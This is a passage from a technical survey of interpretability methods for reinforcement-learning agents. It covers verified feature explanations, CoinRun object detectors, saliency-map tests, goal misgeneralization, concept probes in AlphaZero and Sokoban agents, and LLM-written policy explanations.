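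De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, address a problem with the verifier itself. On large networks it often runs out of time without a proof or a counterexample. The usual procedure then keeps the feature, so a slow verifier makes the explanation look larger than it is. De Palma and colleagues instead sort features into three groups:

- invariants, which the verifier has proved can vary without changing the output
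- counterfactuals, for which it has found a change of output
- unknowns, for which it ran out of time

In the paper's example, a medical classifier has nine features. The usual procedure returns features 6, 7 and 9, although the verifier found a counterexample only for feature 6. The new procedure lets feature 7 vary during later checks because no counterexample shows that it matters, and it then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9 as well. The resulting explanation has four features instead of three, but it separates the three with counterexamples (6, 8 and 9) from feature 7, which remains unknown. The time limit affects which features remain unknown, so a faster computer could give a different explanation of the same decision.

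They report that earlier methods for the strictest kind of verified explanation hardly worked on networks with more than tens of non-linear units or on inputs with more than a few features. Their method found counterfactuals for a handwritten-digit classifier with about 230,000 such units. For one digit, the usual explanation covered a large part of the image, while the counterfactual was a small group of pixels that pointed to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

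Another approach is to train a network that is easier to verify, such as a neural additive model, which has a small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. According to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), this structure reduces the number of verifier runs from exponential to logarithmic, and each run checks only a small one-feature network. But a sum of separate scores can't represent a rule such as "dangerous when the two switches differ". *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models with interactions between features, where finding a minimum set is again Σ₂ᵖ-hard. According to both papers, verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks.

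## Object detectors inside a CoinRun agent

A verified feature set shows which inputs determine a network's answer, but when the input is a game screen, those inputs are pixels, which don't individually correspond to named objects. Researchers can instead look inside the network for parts that respond to whole objects, as Jacob Hilton and colleagues did in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020) for an agent that plays CoinRun.

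In this platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies, lava and circular saws ("buzzsaws"), and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level at random, so memorising a few routes doesn't help. The agent's network receives one 64-by-64-pixel frame at a time and has no memory, but two shaded squares in the corner show how fast the agent is moving. The network outputs a probability for each of nine actions and a value for the state. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted slightly for time.

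### From channels to objects

The network has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image. The third layer has 32 filters, or channels, and each produces a number at every position on the screen. Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret.

To reduce the 32 channels to a few components, they used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They ran a few thousand frames through the network and put the activations in a matrix A, with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. NMF looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is close to A:

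A ≈ W · H

Each row of H is a component, a fixed mixture of channels, and W gives the amount of each component at each position. For example, if there are three channels and the components are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), a position with activations (4, 3, 3) contains the first component twice and the second once. Because no entry of H or W is negative, components cannot cancel each other out.

The researchers labeled each component by hand after looking at the image patches where it was strongest. Labels included "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "left edge of box". Some labels remained uncertain. The coin component also responded to the speed display in the top left corner when the agent was moving right at full speed, so the label "coin" is accurate only elsewhere on the screen.

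### Good news and bad news

A component may respond to an object without affecting the value. Attribution measures that effect by dividing a network's output among the activations that produced it. Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients, the method that Danesh and colleagues applied to branches in finite-state machines. If F computes the value from the layer's activations a, activation aᵢ receives

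aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αa) dα

The integral averages the value's sensitivity to aᵢ as all activations scale from zero to their actual values. The shares add up to F(a) − F(0).

Suppose F = 0.8 + 0.05c − 0.02b², with coin activation c = 2 and buzzsaw activation b = 3. The coin is assigned 0.10 and the buzzsaw −0.18, which add up to the drop from 0.8 to 0.72. Multiplying each activation by F's sensitivity to it at the end point alone would assign the buzzsaw −0.36, twice its actual effect.

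Applying NMF to these attributions worked even better than applying it to the activations, because it finds components that affect the value as well as respond to something. Before applying NMF, the researchers had to separate positive from negative attributions. They then coloured each frame by component, with one picture for positive attributions ("good news") and one for negative ones ("bad news").

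The pictures helped the researchers reconstruct several of the agent's rare failures. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. Because the agent had no memory, it drifted too far right and hit the buzzsaw when it reappeared. The pictures also explained sudden changes in the value. Once it rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. These cases were hand-picked, and the explanations could be wrong even though they are plausible.

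### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

For a stronger test, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen component. If v is the component's direction among the 32 channels, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

which removes the part of any activation that points along v. The components were nearly identical to single channels, so the edit amounted to disconnecting one channel. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 levels each agent failed, by what it hit.

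| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Without the buzzsaw component | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Without the component for enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly increased the failures it was meant to increase. Collisions with enemies moving right also rose after the second edit, probably because enemies can turn around after the agent fails to notice them.

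But the buzzsaw edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the buzzsaws were invisible in the game itself, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw failures that complete blindness would cause. Further edits reached about 50% before they damaged other abilities. The network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the components don't show.

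### Does variety make features readable?

Hilton and colleagues suspected that they could read these components only because the game levels varied so much. According to their diversity hypothesis, a network tends to develop readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. An agent trained on only a few game levels can memorise them, so it doesn't need a general coin detector.

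They varied the number of training levels across seven values and trained two networks at each value. Two researchers scored how interpretable each network's features were, so each average and range below comes from four scores.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
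| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

When the network was trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly throughout a level, and the features focused on background objects. The network had apparently memorised how many steps were left. The scores rose substantially between 1,000 and 30,000 levels, but they were subjective, and the scorers often disagreed about networks trained on few levels. The scorers could also partly guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

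The other layers fit the hypothesis. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, but not their appearance or the rules of the game. Early layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns, and later layers mixed objects in ways nobody could decipher.

Another experiment fits less well with the idea that varied training images make features easier to interpret. Feature visualisation starts with random noise and changes the image until it strongly activates a neuron. This often produces recognisable patterns for networks that classify photographs, but it produced clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent. Retraining the agent on randomly generated object images made its training data more varied but didn't help. Hilton and colleagues suggest that variety may help only if the task requires the agent to deal with it.

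### Saliency maps put to the test

Few researchers in this field edit weights. Most who explain agents visually stop at a saliency map. They compute the map from gradients for individual pixels, or they blur a patch or cover an object and measure how much the output changes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used such maps. Researchers used the map to explain the agent's behaviour in 40 cases, but they ran further experiments for only three claims.

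They then tested three such explanations by changing the game state and rendering a new screen from it. Blurring pixels instead can create screens that never occur in the game, and the network's output on those screens may mean little.

The first test used Breakout, where agents are said to aim the ball at tunnels through the wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel, consistent with this explanation. But the tunnel became less salient when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks to one side, and more salient when they moved them to the other. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern. The agent may still have aimed at the original tunnel, but it hadn't learned a general rule about tunnels.

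In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The agent did depend on the score, since changing it made the agent play worse to varying degrees, usually because it died early. But the maps looked much the same whichever way the researchers changed the score, so they couldn't show which changes would make the agent play worse.

Enemies in Amidar also seemed more salient when they were close to the player, as if the agent were watching for danger, but measurements over 1,000 frames didn't support this. Distance and saliency had a statistically significant correlation for only two of the five enemies, and those correlations were weak and had opposite signs. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on their saliency. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them.

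The buzzsaw edit is the kind of experiment they call for. Hilton and colleagues made no such edit for the coin, which turned out to be the more doubtful case.

### Moving the coin

In CoinRun, the coin always lies at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

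An agent's coin collection rate can hide this, since the coin may lie in its path. In a similar experiment reported in *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Hilton and colleagues explained why attribution struggles with objects that always appear together. Suppose the value should rise by two points when the end of the level comes into view. The first two networks below are their example, and the third extends it.

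| Network | Points for coin | Points for wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks perform equally well in training, where the coin and the wall always appear together. Only levels that separate the coin from the wall can distinguish the networks.

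The value network that Langosco and colleagues trained resembled C. They compared its output on 950 images with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps of the same network were less clear. The wall was at least as prominent as the coin in these maps, but the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

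The action network had learned something different. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the value was highest just before the wall. The agent was therefore heading right, not towards the wall. A correct explanation of the value can still fail to explain the action, because the two outputs may depend on different things.

Hilton and colleagues' agents had a different network from these agents and played an older version of the game. In their agent, coins usually raised the value, and so did a yellow-brown shape that looked like a coin. But that shape happened to be next to a wall, as real coins are. A detector that responds to coins isn't enough to show that the coin is a reason for running right. To show that, one would have to move or remove the coin, leave the wall in place, and see whether the agent's actions change.

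Training on many levels isn't enough either. The agents that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels, a number at which Hilton and colleagues found most features readable, but those levels lacked variety in the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere.

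Labels based on example images have the same weakness. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Someone labeling a detector from the training images might have called it a "line" detector, but the label "yellow" would have been a better guide to the agent's choice.

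### Describing neurons with trees

If the state consists of named quantities instead of pixels, an algorithm can write the label. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, fit a decision tree to each neuron. Unlike VIPER's trees, which predict the action, these predict how strongly the neuron responds:

1. The robot acts, and the researchers record the state and each neuron's response.
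2. For each neuron, they fit a tree that predicts the response from the state.
3. They read each path through the tree as a description, such as "the car is less than 0.2 metres from the lane centre and its heading error is at most 0.1 radians".
4. They train a classifier to infer the path from the neuron's response alone, because a robot with only a camera may not know its exact state.

In half-cheetah, the simulated running robot, one neuron's activity followed the phases of the gait. Another neuron was most active when the robot was about to trip or flip over. Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

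They also measured how clearly a network divides its work among its neurons. For each tree path, their "mutual information gap" compares how informative the best and second-best neurons are about whether the robot is on that path. A large gap means that one neuron is far more informative than any other. Of six types of small network, neural circuit policies, which are based on differential equations, had the largest gap in all three tasks. In the driving task, their gap was 0.39, compared with 0.20 for the next best type.

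Network types with larger gaps also tended to have smaller trees, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.77. Wang and colleagues used tree size instead of testing human readers, because an earlier study found that people take longer over larger explanations. The trees can use only quantities people chose to record, and they describe single moments. They show when a neuron responds, but not whether the robot would act differently without that neuron.

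### Clusters of similar situations

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, label whole situations. They add a module to the agent that places similar states close together on a two-dimensional map and assigns each state to one of eight clusters. The module trains with the agent and passes the cluster number back to the policy. It therefore explains a modified agent, which plays about as well as the original. Once trained, the map doesn't change with the random seed, unlike the t-SNE maps that Zahavy and colleagues used for Atari agents.

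The agents played Procgen games, which have randomly generated levels and include CoinRun. In two of the three games where the researchers compared trained with untrained networks, states in the same cluster differed considerably more in their pixels after training. This suggests that the clusters reflect more than visual similarity. Fifteen people watched clips from the clusters and rated how well they matched the given descriptions, with average ratings between 4.16 and 4.36 out of 5. But they had read the descriptions before judging, and agreeing with a description is easier than naming a cluster unaided.

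The descriptions can also be wrong about what triggers a cluster. In Ninja, the agent has to touch a mushroom at the right end of the level, and Zhang and colleagues described one cluster as the agent moving to the right edge and touching the mushroom. But the agent entered that cluster when the right-hand wall came into view. In an episode where the wall was visible but the mushroom wasn't, the agent stayed in the cluster and went back and forth on a ledge.

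In Jumper, where a radar points to a carrot, the researchers deleted the carrot from a frame in the cluster "touching the carrot below". The frame stayed in that cluster, so its placement probably depended on the radar. These are single examples, but they match the moved-coin results in that people named the goal while the network responded to something that usually accompanied it.

### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

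NMF reduced 32 channels to a few components. A sparse autoencoder instead describes a network's activations with a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. The aim is to separate meanings that share the same neurons. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a small transformer that plays the Game of Hidden Rules.

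The player sorts nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects each move. This version has two possible rules, which assign every shape to different buckets. The best strategy is to try one rule and switch to the other if the first move fails. The agent largely played this way, although it was never told which rule applied.

The autoencoder turns an activation vector h into a list z of non-negative features. Training minimises

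‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction of h. The second term penalises active features, and the third rewards features from which one can predict ℓ, the agent's scores for the possible actions.

Tan and colleagues then looked for features that indicated the chosen shape or bucket with at least 80% precision, meaning the concept was present in at least 80% of the cases where the feature was active. Together, these features covered all of the decisions in which the concept was present for buckets, and 78.5% of them for shapes.

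The selected features had perfect coverage, but when any of those for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3% of the time. Several precise features can form an imprecise group. For example, if four features are all active in the same 80 correct cases, and each is also active in 20 different wrong ones, each has a precision of 80%, but the group is correct in only 80 of 160 cases, or 50%. Perfect coverage is also less impressive because the third training term already encourages the features to preserve the agent's action, which includes the bucket.

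Individual features were more informative. One was active at the start of games when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, which was right about half the time. This fits the strategy of testing one rule first. The agent trained on only two rules, and Tan and colleagues didn't vary that number, so they couldn't test the diversity hypothesis.

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) applies a similar autoencoder, with 2,048 features and at most 64 active at a time, to a robot policy that takes images and language as input. It looks for features associated with success and failure across 500 runs. Such a feature could help predict a failure without causing it. Testing for causation would require running the policy with the feature removed, as Hilton and colleagues did with the buzzsaw component.

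## Testing for concepts inside chess and Sokoban agents

Hilton and colleagues used an algorithm to find components in a CoinRun agent and named them afterwards. With a probe, researchers instead start with a named concept, such as "the opponent threatens checkmate", and test whether they can read it from the network's activations.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe is a small model that predicts a concept from the activations z of one layer, while the network itself stays fixed. For a yes/no concept it computes

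g(z) = σ(w · z + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. For a graded concept the probe leaves out σ. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

where c is the concept's true value. The second term pushes most weights to zero, so that the probe relies on few activations.

Suppose the memory of the robot with the broken gripper sensor consists of two numbers. They are (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.8) in two states where the robot carries a part, and (0.1, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) in two states where it doesn't. A probe with w = (10, 0) and b = −5 outputs more than 0.5 exactly when the first number exceeds 0.5, so it classifies all four states correctly.

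A probe's high accuracy doesn't by itself show that the network has learned a concept. A chess position already contains everything needed to work out whether there is a mate threat, so the network can only make that information easier to read. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, and if it does equally well, the network hasn't made the concept any easier to read. They also train a probe on an untrained network, because random weights mix the inputs in thousands of arbitrary ways, and some of the mixtures may happen to reveal the concept. (The untrained transformer in the section on finite-state machines did nearly as well as the trained one for a similar reason.) The probe also has to stay simple, because a powerful one could work out the mate threat by itself.

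### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues probed a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for each move and a value for the position, and a tree search uses these outputs to examine possible continuations. They probed only the network, which has 20 layers with 16,384 activations each.

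Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose evaluation function scores features such as material, king safety and mobility. The researchers added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and repeated this for every layer and for many stages of AlphaZero's training. For each concept, the resulting map shows the layers and training steps at which probes can read it. The map includes the raw input as layer 0 and the untrained network as step 0, which serve as controls.

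Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about step 32,000 of the million training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off around layer 10. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), a longer preprint, also describes the exceptions. In the table, r² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average.

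| Concept | Where and when the probes could read it |
| --- | --- |
| Stockfish's total score | r² above 0.75 after ten layers, from 64,000 steps |
| The opponent could checkmate in one move | accuracy rises through the whole network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats and imbalance | best in an early layer, then much worse |
| One side's piece count | everywhere, including the raw input |
| Number of pawns on the bishop's colour | poorly even at its best |

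The concepts that the probes detect poorly disproportionately concern pawns. The probing method may be responsible, because pawns can stand on many squares and the penalty discourages the probe from using many weights. For example, the difference in piece counts is one sum minus another, so a linear probe without the penalty could calculate it exactly from the raw input. The penalised probe could recover it only after the network was trained. In this case, the network had only packed a concept already computable from the input into fewer activations.

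The drop in later layers is also ambiguous. The network may have used the concept in an intermediate calculation and then discarded it, or may still encode the concept in a way that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy for concepts such as control of the centre reached 85% in early layers and fell to 50–65% in deeper ones. If these are yes/no concepts with balanced examples, 50% is no better than guessing.

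The probes' errors can also be informative. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out such captures because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the rest.

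### Readable is not the same as used

To find out which concepts matter for AlphaZero's value estimate, McGrath and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the estimate from Stockfish's scores for those concepts. Material and space had measurable weights after 2,000 training steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility emerged later and grew substantially only from about 32,000 steps. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, reached a similar view by studying games between versions of AlphaZero. He thought the version at 32,000 steps beat the one at 16,000 because it valued the pieces more accurately, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king.

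Imbalance, the score for the mix of pieces on each side, received almost no weight, although the probes could detect it in early layers. So a network can represent a concept that has little to do with its value estimate. Even a large weight would show only that the concept and the value estimate are correlated, not that the network uses the concept.

A perfectly accurate probe can mislead. Suppose both numbers in the robot's memory always indicate whether it carries a part, but only the first affects its next action. A probe that relies on the second number is always right, but changing that number would not change what the robot does. Nor would this result show that the robot ignores whether it carries a part, because it gets that information from the first number.

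Intervening on the chess position instead of the activations is difficult because concepts are entangled. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. One can't change whether the queen can be captured without changing other concepts too. They considered editing the activations, but warned that this might put the network in a state that never occurs in play, where its output could be incoherent.

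### Searching for concepts without names

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activations and looked for directions that explain why AlphaZero chooses one plan over another.

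AlphaZero's tree search supplies the examples. From a given position, it yields the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those after t moves of a worse one. The search for a concept is then an optimisation problem:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to T

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at every step. If the plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Keeping the sum of the weights small again limits the concept to few activations. As printed, the problem has a useless solution, since v = 0 satisfies every constraint and has the smallest possible sum. The actual calculation must therefore include another condition, such as requiring the two sides to differ by at least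 1.

Under that condition, suppose a layer has two activations and each line has two moves. The preferred line gives (3, 1) and then (4, 1), and the worse one gives (1, 1) and then (2, 2). The differences are (2, 0) and (2, −1), and the smallest vector whose dot product with each is at least 1 is v = (0.5, 0), which doesn't use the second activation. In a layer with 16,384 activations, many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so Schut and colleagues add worse lines that branch off after the first or second move, or later.

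They looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. Such positions should involve something that the program learned late. Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- Teachability: another network must be able to learn the concept from examples. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trains on some of these positions, and the researchers test it on the others.
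- Novelty: the researchers try to reconstruct v from patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They keep the concept only if AlphaZero's games give the smaller error, however many patterns they use.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 in every 1,000 passed both.

For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept's positions than students trained on the concept did. They also improved less on random positions, so the concept's examples seem to have taught general chess skill as well as the concept. The novelty filter is also limited because it measures whether a pattern is typical of the games people have played, which is not quite the same as whether a grandmaster would understand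 it.

### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each was assigned three or four concepts, with different ones for each player. They first attempted four puzzles per concept without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

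| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

All four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions between the tests, so the scores don't show how much they would have improved without doing so. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The network experiment controlled for this by training some students on random positions. A similar control for the grandmasters would show them AlphaZero's solutions to puzzles unrelated to the concept.

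Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error is too small to fit their other results. If eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the standard error across 13 concepts is at least 0.3, which puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero instead of seven. They describe the study as only a proof of concept.

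It is also unclear what the players learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero places a bishop where it provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and a later queen sacrifice works only because of this weakness. In another puzzle for the same concept, it repositions its queen to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The researchers describe the common idea as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but concede that this description may be incomplete. The grandmaster who worked on this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, which is too few puzzles to tell whether he had grasped it.

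### Plans on a Sokoban board

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed concepts inside an agent's network to see whether its moves changed, which none of these chess experiments did. The agent plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the section on user concepts. It has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable.

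The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a recurrent network that other researchers introduced in 2019. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates its memory three times, in steps called ticks. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure, but it plays as if it planned ahead, and it solves more levels if it has extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether it really plans, by which they mean that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

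They guessed that a plan would consist of a separate entry for each square, and tested two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: from which direction will the agent next step onto this square, if at all?
- Box push direction: in which direction will the agent next push a box off this square, if at all?

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. If the agent will push a box two squares to the right and never move it again, the box's current square and the next one have the value "right", and the square where the box ends up has the value "never". The researchers can label a square only after the episode, because both concepts describe what the agent will do.

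The simplest probe reads the 32 numbers for one square and has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five values. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore calculated an F1 score for each value and averaged the five scores. The same probe can score at most 0.2 on this measure.

Probes on all three layers did far better than probes on the raw board. Reading a 3-by-3 patch instead of a single square helped the agent probes only slightly but helped the raw-board probes a lot, so the agent seems to store the entry for a square at that square. The raw-board control is fairly easy to beat, since a single square's contents don't show where the other boxes, walls and targets are. An untrained DRC would be a stricter control because its layers also pass information between squares.

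### Plans that improve with time

The researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, and the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grew at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which finds a route efficiently by starting at both ends. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box should go to which target.

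Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over these ticks. The scores measure how well the probes predict what the agent eventually did, so they would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. Bush and colleagues interpret them as the quality of the plan, which is plausible because extra time helps the agent solve more levels.

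The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the evidence that it has them. The evidence for evaluation consists mainly of examples in which an arrow path improves. A network could also make such corrections with learned rules of thumb, without predicting what would happen if it followed the original path.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent acts on these plans, Bush and colleagues edited its memory during play. A probe computes a score for each value k by multiplying the square's memory g by a weight vector wₖ. The edit adds this vector to the memory:

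g′ = g + wₖ

The probe's score for k then rises by |wₖ|², so its output is certain to move towards k. The edit tests whether the agent's moves also change, which depends on the network.

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route, which meant walking it in one set of 200 levels and pushing a box along it in another. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of similar length.

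| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

This control is necessary because random vectors can also succeed. With only two routes, anything that disturbs the short one can send the agent down the other. For the agent's route, the standard deviation across the five sets of random vectors was almost as large as the average in layer 1 and larger than the average in layers 2 and 3, so some sets must have worked far more often than others. The difference between the rows is the evidence that the agent uses the concepts. It is large for the agent's route in every layer and smallest for the box's route in layer 1.

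The edit also changed the rest of the plan. In the examples shown, the researchers added a direction at only one square, but the probes then detected arrows along the whole long route. This would be hard to explain if the arrows merely correlated with the agent's decisions.

Training history also gives support, though weaker. Over the first 50 million training steps, the more accurately the probes could detect the two concepts, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time. But many abilities improve during training, so two can improve together without one causing the other. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment, where a plan may not divide as neatly into squares.

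### From concepts to circuits

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already found a plan in such a network that affects its behaviour and predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. This seemingly pointless circling gives the network more ticks before it has to commit to a push, and training rewards the behaviour.

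*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines how the network computes what it stores. Many of a DRC's channels directly represent the tendency to move in a particular direction, some for the near future and others for later. The paper calls these "path channels". It calls the filters that lengthen the paths "plan extension kernels". Someone who knows each channel's role doesn't have to guess a concept and train a probe for it, as Bush and colleagues did. Their probes would have missed any part of the plan that isn't about directions on squares.

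Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that Leela, an open-source chess engine, internally represents future moves in puzzles it solves, and that disturbing these representations changes its output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats their tests on puzzles where the network loses the right answer, to see whether look-ahead fails there. It concludes that learned preferences can override the look-ahead. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a concept without showing that the concept decides the move.

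More recent work tests individual parts of chess networks by switching them off. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes one such experiment by Litman on Maia-3, a five-million-parameter model. Litman found one attention head, a unit that passes information between squares, whose distinctive role is to suppress aimless knight moves. "Aimless" is a person's summary of the moves it suppresses, so it needs the same kind of check as the labels on the CoinRun components.

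## Questions in free text and about sequences of events

Hayes and Shah's system answers three kinds of question, and each has to fit a template. A user can't ask why a rescue robot ignored a particular victim, or what a car does between getting stuck behind another car and reaching the far lane. Two systems from 2025 accept a wider range of questions. One gives a language model a description of the policy and has it write explanations in ordinary prose. The other lets people describe a sequence of events and returns video clips of the agent going through it.

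### From a decision path to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, produce an explanation in four steps:

1. They fit a decision tree to the agent's choices with DAgger, the procedure on which VIPER builds.
2. For the state in question, they follow the tree from root to leaf and write out every test on the way as a short statement, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble".
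3. They put these statements and the agent's action into a prompt, along with a description of the task, instructions for reading the statements, and three sample explanations by a human expert.
4. A language model writes the explanation.

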